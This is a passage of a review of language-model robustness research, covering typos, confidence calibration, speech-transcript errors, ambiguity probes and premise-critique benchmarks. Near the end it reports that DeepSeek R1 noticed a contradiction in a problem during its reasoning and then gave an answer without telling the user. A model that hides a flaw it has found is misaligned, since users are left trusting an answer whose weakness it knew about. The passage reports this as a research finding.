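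The researchers searched for typo heads by comparing how evenly each attention head spreads its attention over the text with and without typos. The heads that changed most spread it more widely when there were typos, which fits the idea that repair uses the whole sentence. Switching off the 1.5% of heads that changed most lowered the smallest model's accuracy on typos from 0.86 to 0.75, while switching off random heads lowered it to 0.80. In the largest model, accuracy was lower with random heads switched off (0.33) than with the typo heads switched off (0.67). This may be due to chance, because the researchers ran each experiment once and a single random draw of 22 heads could include a vital one. The evidence for specialized typo heads is weaker than the evidence for typo neurons.

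### How much accuracy typos cost

Few people would make a typo like "s5wan". *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a program that imitates real typing errors. It simulates hitting neighboring keys and swapping letters typed by different hands, puts more typos in longer words, and leaves numbers intact. Readers of English judged about 10 of 15 sentences with MulTypo's errors to be natural, compared with about 5 of 15 for edits that ignored the keyboard layout.

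With typos in 70% of words, Gemma 3 4B scored 38.8% on school mathematics problems when MulTypo generated realistic typos, but only 12.0% when the edits ignored the keyboard layout. Zhao and colleagues suggest that realistic typos do less harm because models' training data contain similar ones. Experiments that insert random characters may therefore exaggerate the harm from ordinary typos.

Their main experiment covered 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and 12 languages. The damage depended on the task. Typos in 10% of words hardly affected the Qwen family when the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, but lowered its reading comprehension score from just over 50% to about 45%. Mathematics scores fell the most. Gemma models with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, dropped from about 48% to 33% when 40% of words had typos. Putting more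 solved examples in the prompt raised scores but did not reduce the loss from typos.

Typos usually lowered larger models' scores less. With typos in 10% of words, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score across all tasks and the largest lost 3.7%. The OLMo family showed a similar trend, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%. All of these models are small by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence of how typos affect the strongest systems of 2026.

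Language mattered too. Gemma lost 11.9% of its score in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali, whereas its English score rose by 2.0%, presumably by chance. Zhao and colleagues describe English as consistently the most robust language, but Qwen lost more in English (5.6%) than in French (3.3%), German (4.0%) or Russian (4.7%). It lost 17.5% in Bengali.

### Whether confidence still ranks the answers

Wrong answers to noisy prompts would be easier to manage if the model's confidence fell along with its accuracy. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 uncertainty scores, including semantic entropy and verbalized confidence, after changing one random character in each question. The test used trivia and school mathematics questions and two 2024 models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini. Most scores ranked right answers above wrong ones about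 as well as before, even with two characters changed. Telling the model to be confident worsened the rankings more than changing one or two characters did.

Changing one or two characters in a whole question adds very little noise. In *Unsure but Certain*, released in August 2026 ahead of formal publication, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2027) swapped neighboring letters at a rate of 15%. On school mathematics problems, the AUROC of Llama 3 8B's confidence, measured as the geometric mean of its token probabilities, fell from 0.741 to 0.628. Qwen 2.5 7B's AUROC was already low and fell only from 0.624 to 0.612. An isolated typo can therefore leave the ranking intact while heavier noise degrades it. This test is harsher than ordinary misspelling, however, because the swaps also altered numbers in over half of the problems, which may have changed the right answer.

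A confidence score that stays the same when the wording changes can still be a poor one. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models. They kept each question fixed but reworded the instruction around it in ten ways, such as changing "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". Their robustness measure is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the confidence across wordings that led to equivalent answers. On two of their question sets, every method scored between 0.89 and 0.99.

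However, most methods also gave nearly the same confidence to answers with different meanings. One of them, a probe that reads the model's activations before the model writes anything, gives every answer to the same question the same score. Verbalized confidence scored 0.98 for robustness on a set of questions about less well-known facts, yet it differed from accuracy by 0.61 on average. Xia and colleagues did not test typos, but the same caution applies to them. Confidence should stay the same if a typo leaves the answer intact but fall if the typo causes an error, so a score that never changes will be wrong in the second case.

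### A signal that the confidence leaves out

Most of Yadav and colleagues' experiments are on diffusion language models. A diffusion model starts with an answer made of blanks and fills them in over several passes, beginning where its probabilities are highest, whereas an ordinary model writes from left to right. The same letter swaps reduced the accuracy of the diffusion model LLaDA 8B on the mathematics problems from 56% to 37%. Its average confidence barely changed, from 0.988 to 0.982, and the AUROC of that confidence fell from 0.666 to 0.575.

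A standard adjustment that lowered all the confidence values reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.610 to 0.133. The AUROC stayed at 0.575 because the adjustment doesn't change the order of the answers when ranked by confidence.

A linear probe on the model's activations distinguished noisy questions from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98, but when Yadav and colleagues used a noise probe to predict which answers were right, it reached only 0.533. They explain that correctness depends on the answer, while noise is a property of the question. Every question in that test was also noisy, so detecting noise could do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. But the accuracies above imply that even a perfect noise detector would predict correctness with an AUROC of only about 0.59 on an equal mix of clean and noisy questions.

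A probe trained on the activations at the answer's tokens did better. The researchers trained it on 200 noisy problems to predict whether each answer was correct, and it reached 0.665 on new problems with letter swaps. They repeated the experiment with real misspellings from a Wikipedia list of 3,212, which changed about 16% of the words but none of the numbers. The probe then reached 0.781, compared with 0.633 for the model's own confidence.

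LLaDA solved 76.5% of the problems with real misspellings, more than the 56% it solved on clean text in the main experiment. The two runs probably differed in some other way, so their accuracies aren't comparable. The gap between 0.781 and 0.633 is more trustworthy, because both scores rank the same answers.

LLaDA's activations therefore contain information about whether an answer is right that its confidence mostly doesn't reflect. To test whether the model could use this information, Yadav and colleagues steered the activations along the direction the probe had learned. This barely changed the probability of the model's existing answer, and new answers generated under the same steering were no more accurate. An outside observer can still use the information to decide which answers to trust.

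The finding partly carries over to ordinary models. On Llama 3 8B, a probe of the same kind raised the AUROC from 0.628 to 0.721 under letter swaps and made no significant difference on clean text. The result for real misspellings comes from LLaDA. The probe helped on five of eleven question sets and brought no gain on the other six, and on one of those six it lowered the AUROC by 0.070. It also needs new training examples for each task.

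Sampling worked better than the probe but required more computation. On LLaDA's answers to the problems with letter swaps, agreement with one additional answer had an AUROC of 0.711, agreement with ten had 0.842, and semantic entropy over ten answers had 0.791. A developer who can run a few extra samples therefore has little need for the probe on noisy questions with a single right answer.

Asking a model to repair the prompt first seems less promising. Yadav and colleagues had LLaDA and Llama rewrite the noisy problems they had confidently got wrong, then solve the rewritten versions. The rewrites restored about 70% of the original numbers, but both models solved only 23% of the problems.

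### Thresholds set on clean text

Many systems act on an answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold and pass the rest to a person. Developers use examples to choose a threshold at which, say, 95% of the accepted answers are right. Noise can shift the confidence scores or the error rate enough that the threshold no longer gives this accuracy, even if the ranking of answers by confidence stays the same.

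Bakman and colleagues tested whether thresholds chosen on one set of questions work on another, but they did not test them on typos. They chose thresholds meant to catch a given share of wrong answers to trivia questions, then measured how far the actual share was from the target. For semantic entropy on Llama 3 8B, the average gap was 3.5 percentage points when they set the thresholds on other trivia questions and 7.3 when they set them on mathematics. For the method that asks a model whether its answer is true, the gap grew from 3.5 to 25.5 points.

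Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, tested noise on typed decision models, which choose from options supplied by the caller and return a probability for each, without writing any text. The models had to identify what people wanted from short commands to a digital assistant. Brom and Weigang used 1,000 different samples of clean commands to set thresholds for accepting answers, aiming for 95% accuracy among those accepted. They then applied these thresholds to other clean commands and to noisy versions with typos in 10% of words, swapped words, and no punctuation or accents.

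| Model | Language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Thresholds missing the 95% target, clean | Thresholds missing the 95% target, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Jev 1.13 | English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Laya, as released | Portuguese | 73.2% | 64.6% | 18% | 98% |
| Laya, as released | English | 81.6% | 74.4% | 1% | 18% |
| Laya, fine-tuned | Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
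| Laya, fine-tuned | English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |

The fine-tuned version of Laya lost only 3.4 points of accuracy, yet nearly every threshold failed, probably because a model with 97.3% accuracy can meet a 95% target while accepting almost everything. Its threshold then filters out very little, so once overall accuracy drops below 95%, most of the new errors get through. Jev in Portuguese had no such margin on clean text, so it presumably needed stricter thresholds, and fewer of them failed.

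Brom and Weigang also searched for the most damaging typos they could make. A single typo changed the fine-tuned Laya's decision on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese commands, and three changed it on 77.5%. In English, misspelling "open temperature" as "open temprature" changed the decision from a weather request to a music request. Among the decisions that changed, the median probability before the typo was 0.9999. High confidence on a clean prompt is therefore little assurance that a typo won't change the decision, though random typos do far less harm than these worst-case ones.

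Brom and Weigang added random noise to half of the training commands before fine-tuning Laya. This raised accuracy on noisy commands by 1.6 points in Portuguese and 0.8 in English, without lowering it on clean ones. The Portuguese gain made up about half of the accuracy lost to noise.

The other remedy is to recalibrate the model by fitting a correction that maps its confidence to its observed accuracy. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), putting all text in capitals raised Laya's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted on clean text reduced the error to 0.169, and one fitted on capitalized text reduced it to 0.116. For a fine-tuned model, the same corrections reduced the error under capitals from 0.202 to 0.160 and 0.091, respectively. A correction fitted on clean text therefore helps, but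 fitting it on examples that contain the noise users produce helps more.

### Errors in speech transcripts

Speech recognition errors differ from typos because a recognizer that mishears a word usually writes another correctly spelled word. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026), substitutions made up about 60% of the errors, missing words just under 40% and added words 4%. The system substituted pronouns, which speakers often pronounce indistinctly, more often than any other class of word. Swapping "he" for "she" leaves a fluent sentence with no sign of the error.

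*Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives an example in which a speech recognizer transcribed the command "Heat down" as "Feet down". The language model that received the transcript chose the wrong object and action. An ideal reader would probably have recovered the command, since "Feet down" is an unlikely thing to say to a heating system. A model that processed the audio directly often recovered the meaning, but it also made mistakes, such as replacing "rap" with "rock".

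A stronger language model may not cope better with transcription errors. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found that these errors caused similar losses in models of different ability, and that a single wrong character could change the question. Warning the model about possible errors did not help much. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 65.5% to 64.8% for one model and from 51.6% to 48.2% for another, and rose from 68.4% to 69.0% for a third. The study's explanation is that the speech recognizer has already discarded information the language model would need. That explanation is general, although the study tested only synthesized Korean speech.

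The speaker can supply that information again. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026), in *Ask, Don't Guess*, built a system that marks doubtful stretches of a transcript as a person talks and asks them to repeat only those words. They trained it on pairs of recordings of the same speech, one from a distant microphone and one from a close one, so that it learned to flag errors that clearer audio would fix. Asking is not worthwhile when the error is between words that sound alike, such as "their" and "there", because repeating the word would not help.

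The recognizer's own uncertainty was a poor indicator of these errors. When Parashar and colleagues required 70% of the flagged tokens to be real errors, the entropy of the recognizer's predictions caught 4.0% of the errors on one set of meeting recordings, while the trained system caught 32.5%. On the dinner-party recordings, one of the four sets, the two were about equal (11.0% and 10.0%). Asking speakers to repeat the flagged words cut the word error rate by up to 24%.

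### Prompts in non-native English

Non-native writing can contain misspellings, but it also differs from native writing in vocabulary, grammar and organization. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tried to separate these effects. They took users' real Chinese-language requests for writing help and had a language model translate them into English at different levels of skill. They set the level separately for content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). They then gave 5,000 of the resulting prompts to 34 open models.

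The models largely did not copy misspellings into their replies. They did mirror weak organization and vocabulary, and less fluent prompts received worse replies overall. For each dimension of fluency that Zhou and colleagues kept in their analysis, one more point on a four-point scale was associated with a reply that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. Each effect is small, but a less fluent writer may score lower on several dimensions at once.

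Some of the loss may come from altered meaning rather than awkward wording. Human raters gave the translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning, so the request may have changed slightly in a few prompts. A language model graded the replies, and its scores correlated only moderately with human scores (0.55). Because the prompts imitate learners' English, the experiment cannot show how models respond to dialects, which have their own consistent rules.

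## How models represent ambiguity internally

When a user asks "When did *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* come out?", a model may give one date without expressing doubt. Its activations might still encode that the question has two readings. If so, a developer could use a probe to detect the ambiguity before the model writes anything, and have the system ask which date the user wants.

Showing that a model represents ambiguity requires evidence for three claims. First, a probe can tell ambiguous prompts from clear ones using the model's activations. Second, the probe responds to ambiguity itself rather than to something that often accompanies it, such as a short question. Third, this information affects the model's reply. A successful probe shows only that the information can be decoded, as the failed attempt to improve LLaDA's answers by steering illustrates.

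### Probes that need one to three dimensions

In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue for all three claims in three small models from 2024: Mistral 7B, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B. They took ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and SituatedQA, a dataset of questions whose answers depend on time or place, and paired each with a clear version that supplies the missing detail. For example, "Who was the president in 1989?" becomes "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?"

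The researchers ran each question through the model and recorded the activations at layer 14, which in Mistral and LLaMA are 4,096 numbers per token. They averaged these lists over all T tokens in the prompt:

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T.

They then trained a linear probe of the form

P(ambiguous) = σ(w · h̄ + b),

where w holds one weight for each position in the list, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The training set had 400 ambiguous and 400 clear questions, and the test set had 1,000 of each.

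Zhang and colleagues ranked the positions in the list, or dimensions, by the size of their weights in the probe to see which ones it relied on. They then added random noise to the top-ranked dimensions and looked for the largest drop in accuracy. Disturbing one dimension was enough to produce this drop in Mistral and Gemma, while LLaMA required three. They call these dimensions "ambiguity-encoding neurons", but they are part of the list that passes from layer to layer, unlike the typo neurons, which sit inside a layer. They trained new probes on these dimensions alone, then steered the models by changing them. The table shows the results on AmbigQA. The last two columns give the share of ambiguous questions on which steering switched a model from answering directly to abstaining.

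| Model | Critical dimensions | Probe accuracy, all dimensions | Probe accuracy, critical dimensions only | Abstention, steering critical dimensions | Abstention, steering all dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2070 | 93.3% | 90.3% | 18.0% | 68.8% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 788, 1384, 4062 | 90.7% | 88.6% | 52.0% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 1995 | 95.3% | 92.0% | 13.2% | 53.6% |

On SituatedQA, the full probes reached 94.1% to 97.1%, and the same dimensions had the largest weights. Zhang and colleagues' four comparison methods scored between 47% and 62% across both datasets. Three of these prompt the model to classify the question or to choose between answering and clarifying, and the fourth compares the entropy of the model's output before and after it rewrites the question. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on 800 labelled examples from the same dataset. Even so,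 the results show that a probe can use the activations to separate these two sets of questions.

The accuracy may be too high for a detector of real ambiguity, which should disagree with AmbigQA's labels fairly often because some of them are wrong. A detector of some other difference between the original questions and their rewrites could match the labels even where they are wrong.

### The length objection

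A rewrite is usually longer than the original because it adds a detail. "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" has eight words, and the clear version, which specifies the NBA, has ten. A probe that could estimate length would do well on this test even if the model had no representation of ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues report no control for length.

Averaging over tokens normally removes most information about prompt length, but the average can preserve it if one token has the same huge value in every prompt. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes such values, defining a "massive activation" as one that exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median. In LLaMA 2 7B, the largest was about 2,600 and the median 0.2. Massive activations occur in a few fixed dimensions and on very few tokens, mainly the first. In some models they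 also occur on punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of".

Massive activations depend very little on what the text says. Across 100 texts, the standard deviation of the largest activation was about 6% of its mean in LLaMA 2 7B and 1% in LLaMA 2 13B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, placed each token in LLaMA 3 8B's vocabulary at the start of a text, and 99.77% of them produced massive activations there. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect in LLaMA 3.2 1B with five tokens picked at random, which together have no meaning that could be ambiguous.

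Suppose the first token has a value of 300 in one dimension and the other tokens have values near zero. For a question of T tokens, the average in that dimension is then about 300/T, which is 30 for 10 tokens and 20 for 15. A probe that uses only this dimension, with a threshold of 25, would label every question of fewer than 12 tokens ambiguous. If chat formatting adds 20 tokens to both questions, the averages fall to about 10 and 8.6, so the gap is smaller but the shorter question still has the higher average.

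The question affects the first token's part of the average only through T. Language models of this type process tokens from left to right, so a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. Chat prompts usually begin with a fixed start marker, whose activations are therefore the same for every question and cannot reflect whether the question is ambiguous.

### Which dimensions match

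The objection works only if the critical dimensions are the ones with massive activations. In Mistral 7B they match, as Sun, Chen and colleagues report massive activations in dimension 2070, the one that Zhang and colleagues identify. Sun, Chen and colleagues examined earlier versions of the model, but they found that instruction tuning leaves the positions and values of massive activations largely unchanged. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found massive activations in the base model of version 0.3. Zhang and colleagues used the instruction-tuned model of that version.

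*House of Cards* (2024) reports that Mistral's massive activations sit on the first full stop when a text has no start marker, and on the marker when the text begins with one. The arithmetic above therefore fits Mistral best if the prompts began with the marker, as chat prompts normally do.

The evidence for LLaMA 3.1 8B is less complete. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) counted attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a large share of the model's attention regardless of their meaning. In current models, these are usually the tokens with massive activations. The instruction-tuned version of LLaMA 3.1 8B had 500 sinks in 500 texts, which fits the assumption of one special token per prompt. Its massive activations may lie in dimensions 788, 1384 and 4062, but this still needs confirmation. Running one sentence through the model would be enough to check.

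Gemma 7B is the least certain case. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), its start marker has large values from the outset, and the model creates the contrast by shrinking the other tokens' values. A large gap between the first token and the rest could reveal length in Gemma too, but it is unclear whether dimension 1995 has such a gap.

The depth at which the signal appears also fits the objection. In all three models, probe accuracy leveled off before layer 5, and the probe on Gemma's one critical dimension passed 90% by layer 2. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that models recognize ambiguity early. But AmbigQA's annotators found many of the ambiguities only by reading Wikipedia, and a model is unlikely to have recalled a film's two release dates by its second layer. Massive activations do appear that early, at layer 2 in Mistral, and LLaMA's attention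 sinks appear within the first two layers.

Zhang and colleagues also found that average activation in the critical dimensions differed by an unusually large amount between ambiguous and clear questions. They measured the difference in raw units, which favors dimensions with large values. By that measure, a drop from 30 to 20 is 100 times as large as a drop from 0.3 to 0.2, although both are drops of one third.

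### Whether length is enough

Length may still be too weak a cue to explain an accuracy of 90%. A rewrite is usually longer than its original, but the probe classifies each question separately. An ambiguous question about a film with a long title can have more tokens than a clear question about one with a short title, and a rule based on length would get both wrong. If length alone separated the two sets with, say, 70% accuracy, something else would have to explain the other 20 percentage points. That might be the values that ordinary words have in the same dimension, or other traces of rewriting. For example, one of the ambiguous questions in the study is about the prime minister of "iraq", and a worker who adds a detail may also correct the capitalization.

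Zhang and colleagues offer evidence that the signal is general. Probes trained on the critical dimensions in one dataset worked well on the other. This rules out a cue specific to AmbigQA or SituatedQA, but it doesn't rule out question length, because both datasets produce clear questions by adding words.

The probes also labelled 88.7% to 98.5% of 1,000 quiz questions from TriviaQA clear. Almost all of these questions are unambiguous, so a probe that called everything clear would have scored close to 100%. Quiz questions also tend to be long and detailed, so a rule based on length would probably label most of them clear too.

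The length objection is therefore an inference that is well supported for Mistral, plausible for LLaMA and speculative for Gemma. A simple first check would be to train a classifier on the number of tokens alone and compare its accuracy with the probe's. Another would be to leave the first token out of the average.

Testing on questions of equal length would settle the matter. For example, "When did the film actually come out?" is as long as "When did the film premiere in London?", but only the first is ambiguous. If the critical dimensions still separated pairs like this, length could not be the reason. If accuracy fell to 50%, the dimensions would hold no usable information about ambiguity. The same test would be worthwhile for any probe that averages activations over a prompt, including probes for epistemic uncertainty.

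### What steering adds

Steering is Zhang and colleagues' best evidence that the model uses the information, because a probe that measured length could not explain why changing the critical dimensions alters the model's behavior. They tested steering on 500 ambiguous questions per dataset, all of which the model had answered directly, so the abstention rate before steering was 0%. They used GPT-4.1 to classify the new replies, counting both requests for clarification and refusals to answer as abstentions.

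The effect of changing only the critical dimensions varied widely between models. In LLaMA, changing three dimensions produced abstention on 52.0% of AmbigQA questions, compared with 62.8% for changing all of them. In Mistral and Gemma, changing one dimension produced only about a quarter of the full effect. On SituatedQA, changing the critical dimensions produced abstention on 50.4% of questions in LLaMA, 23.8% in Mistral and 11.6% in Gemma, compared with 93.2%, 73.6% and 56.8% for all dimensions. So even if the critical dimensions contain most of the information a probe needs, they account for only a minor part of the change in behavior in Mistral and Gemma.

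Zhang and colleagues emphasize the effect of each critical dimension relative to an average one. This comparison is hard to interpret because steering did not change all dimensions equally. The steering direction was the one along which averaged activations varied most across 100 ambiguous questions on which the model had abstained and 100 clear questions. Dimensions with large values tend to dominate such a direction. If massive activations make some dimensions vary with length, steering will also change those dimensions the most.

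Strong steering could disrupt the model generally. Before each step of computation, the model rescales every token's list of numbers to a standard overall size. If a token has 4,096 values of size 1 and steering adds 300 to one of them, this rescaling shrinks all the others by a factor of nearly five. The model would then have less information about the question's content, so a vague reply or a refusal would be unsurprising. The size of this effect depends on how strong the steering was.

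The direction also mixes ambiguity with abstention. One group contained ambiguous questions that the model had declined to answer, and the other contained clear questions. A suffix added to each prompt reinforced the intended style of response. Steering may therefore have made the model more likely to refuse, rather than making it represent the question as ambiguous.

The sample replies support this interpretation. After steering, Mistral responded to "Who has won the most men's world cups?" by explaining that the answer depends on the context, which at least suggests that it detected several readings. Gemma, asked for the current prime minister of Iraq, replied that it had no access to real-time information, and LLaMA said it could not search for a specific YouTube video. The last two replies count as abstentions, but neither model identified an ambiguity or asked the user for the missing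 detail.

The effect of steering in the opposite direction is harder to attribute to disruption. On AmbigQA questions where the models had abstained, it made LLaMA answer 56.2% of the time, Mistral 20.2% and Gemma 18.4%, close to the rates for the original direction. This suggests that the critical dimensions influence whether the models answer or abstain. However, the result is also compatible with a direction for refusal. And since these models normally answer, almost any disturbance might make them answer questions on which they had narrowly abstained. Applying changes of the same size to other dimensions would show how much of the effect is specific to the critical ones.

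Zhang and colleagues checked whether steering models towards abstention had the side effect of making them answer questions on which they already abstained. At least 92.6% of the replies remained abstentions.

Separating ambiguity from abstention would require two comparisons. Comparing ambiguous questions the model answered with ambiguous questions it declined would give a direction for abstaining. Comparing ambiguous and clear questions that the model answered would give a direction for ambiguity. If steering along the ambiguity direction made the model ask about the missing detail, that would be good evidence that the model uses a representation of ambiguity.

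Steering can show that changing a model's activations is enough to alter its behavior, but not that the model relies on the same information without steering. To test that, researchers need to remove the information and see what the model does worse. Owen and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on massive activations, though not with ambiguous questions. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Setting the massive activations to zero raised Mistral 7B's perplexity from 4.99 to about 26 million, but replacing them with their average values from other texts left it at 4.99. The results for Gemma 7B were similar, with perplexity staying at 6.40 after the replacement.

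The model therefore depends on these values being large but makes little or no use of how they vary from prompt to prompt, as one would expect if they were a built-in constant rather than a signal about the question. However, Owen and colleagues replaced only the massive values, so ordinary tokens may still carry useful information in the same dimensions. One could test this by fixing dimension 2070 at a constant for each token position in Mistral and checking whether the model still abstains more often on ambiguous questions than on clear ones.

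### Words with two meanings and words with one broad meaning

Research on single words allows tighter control, because experimenters can choose a word's meanings and keep the sentence around it nearly the same. In 2019, Aina, Gulordava and Boleda probed an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. They found that its activations contained information about both the word itself and its meaning in context.

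Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, go further by inventing the words. They trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch on recipes or children's stories in which each invented word replaced two existing ones. Some invented words had two unrelated meanings, such as "structalade", which replaced "structure" and "marmalade". Others had one broad meaning, such as "papango", which covered "mango" and "papaya". For the tests on activations, they replaced only half the occurrences of each original word, so that the models learned the originals too.

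The question was whether a hint about the intended meaning changes the activations. The researchers compared "This is another structalade, like the other one" with a version that ends "like the other marmalade". Their reference was the same sentence with "marmalade" in place of "structalade" and no hint. They recorded the activations at the end of each sentence and calculated

shift = ½ [(cos(x₁, y₁) − cos(x₀, y₁)) + (cos(x₂, y₂) − cos(x₀, y₂))].

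Here x₀ is the invented word without a hint, x₁ and x₂ are the same word with a hint towards each meaning, and y₁ and y₂ are the original words. The cosine is close to 1 when two sets of activations point in nearly the same direction. If one hint raises the similarity to "marmalade" from 0.80 to 0.90, and the other raises that to "structure" from 0.70 to 0.76, the shift is 0.08.

The activations for words with two meanings moved towards the intended meaning in the middle layers, while those for words with a broad meaning did not move. Regneri and colleagues suggest that a model may have to choose between unrelated meanings, but can leave a general word general when the detail would not affect what comes next. Without a hint, the activations for words with two meanings were already closer to the more frequent meaning. Similarly, a model might default to the more common reading of a question.

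The researchers also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that very similar words leave little room for a shift. In the recipe data, "mango" and "papaya" have a cosine similarity of 0.90 in a standard measure of word meaning, while the unrelated pairs have about −0.15. If the activations for "papango" already have a similarity of 0.98 to those for "mango", a hint can raise it by at most 0.02.

Another problem is that the hint is the word "marmalade", so a sentence containing it should resemble other sentences about marmalade even if the model has not reinterpreted "structalade". The same would happen with "mango", but for the reason just given, the effect would be too small to see. Replacing "structalade" with an unrelated word would show how much of the shift comes from the hint alone.

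Measuring similarity at the end of a sentence may also hide small changes. In older models including GPT-2, *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found a few "rogue dimensions" that respond strongly to full stops or to the first position and dominate measures of similarity. If Regneri and colleagues' models have such dimensions, similarities measured at a full stop would all be high, whatever the sentence means.

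The models' weights gave weaker evidence of where the models handle these words. With the recipes, a measure of complexity in the middle layers' weights rose as the number of invented words of either kind grew. The pattern did not appear with the children's stories, and Regneri and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

If the contrast between the two kinds of word holds in larger models, it matters for questions like the one about the film. "Come out" is a broad expression there that covers both a premiere and a cinema release, rather than a phrase with two unrelated meanings, so it resembles "papango" more than "structalade". Many AmbigQA questions are of this kind, such as those that leave unclear which event the user means. A model might process such a question without representing the readings as alternatives, and a probe for competing meanings would then detect nothing.

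## False, contradictory and missing premises

Unlike a typo or an ambiguous phrase, a flawed premise leaves no doubt about what the user means. The model has to notice the flaw and point it out.

In linguistics, a presupposition is a statement that a question takes for granted. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) explains that particular words and sentence structures introduce presuppositions. For instance, "Why did Spielberg choose to film it in England?" presupposes that Spielberg filmed it. A model that accepts this presupposition can be wrong without showing any measured uncertainty.

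### One example of each fault

A definition from Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, helps to separate the three faults. For a set of premises P and a question Q, let

Ans(P, Q) = {A : P entails A, and A answers Q}.

A well-posed problem has exactly one answer in this set. If removing a premise changes that number, the result is a missing-premise problem.

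Suppose James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week. His weekly total is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 meters. If the problem leaves out the length of a sprint, the total can't be calculated. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) distinguishes five replies to such a problem. The model can invent a length without saying so, state the length it is assuming, decline to answer, give a conditional answer ("nine times the length of a sprint") or ask for the length. The paper treats asking and conditional answers as better than a generic refusal.

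In one contradictory problem, Mariah used a quarter of a skein of yarn, her grandmother used half a skein, and a skein has 364 yards. The prompt also includes the statement that Mariah used 182 yards, but a quarter of 364 is 91. Together they used 273 yards if the fraction is right and 364 if the added figure is right. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail everything, so Ans(P, Q) contains every number. A good reply points out the conflict and might give both totals.

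A question with a false premise can still have exactly one answer if the premise is accepted. For "How old was the director, Steven Spielberg, when *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* opened in US cinemas?", that answer is 54, Spielberg's age at the time. The film's actual director was Chris Columbus, who was 43. A model can detect a contradiction or a missing premise by examining the prompt, but it needs to know about the film to detect this mistake.

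### Measuring premise critique

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, use the term premise critique for the ability to find such flaws and point them out. They write a prompt as I = (P, Q) and call it flawed if the set of flaws in its premises, F(P), is not empty. A valid critique is a piece of text that identifies one of these flaws and explains it clearly. If O is the model's output and S(I) is the set of valid critiques, the model shows premise critique when

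Components(O) ∩ S(I) ≠ ∅,

meaning that at least one part of the output is a valid critique. The model doesn't have to stop or ask. DeepSeek V3 passed on a problem that gave a school both twice and three times as many boys as girls, because it mentioned the contradiction before calculating with the second figure.

The PCBench benchmark has 1,200 mathematics problems, with 100 for each combination of four error types and three levels of difficulty. GPT-4.1 inserted the errors. Each problem comes in a sound version, a flawed version, and a flawed version with an instruction to check the premises before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini graded the replies.

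The simplest type of error is an inserted sentence that contradicts a stated condition, as in the school problem. A subtler type contradicts something that follows from the conditions, as with Mariah's 182 yards. The other two types put a mistake in a worked solution. In one, the user asks the model to finish the solution. In the other, the mistake might be in the first line, but the user asks the model to explain a different step, such as why the last line multiplies by 1.2.

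Across the 15 models, the average rate of valid critiques was 26% without the instruction to check and 66% with it. The table shows eight of the models. Its last column gives the ratio of the average reply length for flawed problems to that for sound ones, using only the easiest problems and no instruction to check.

| Model | Reasoning model | Critiques without instruction | Critiques with instruction | Length ratio |
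|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 40.5% | 68.8% | 1.75 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 28.2% | 73.2% | 1.39 |
| GPT-4o | No | 11.0% | 57.4% | 1.12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Yes | 38.2% | 77.9% | 1.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 36.2% | 69.8% | 1.62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 19.6% | 67.7% | 2.71 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 14.4% | 73.2% | 3.90 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 4.0% | 74.2% | 2.36 |

The gap means that these models could often find a flaw but either didn't look for it or didn't report it. DeepSeek R1, for example, didn't report the flaw in the knitting problem. In the reasoning it wrote before its answer, it noted that 182 yards contradicts the fraction, but it treated the fraction as a distractor. It then answered 364 without mentioning the conflict. R1 also wrote much less on flawed problems when instructed to check for flaws. On the easiest problems, it averaged 2,590 tokens for flawed versions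 without the instruction and 1,014 with it, compared with 956 for sound versions.

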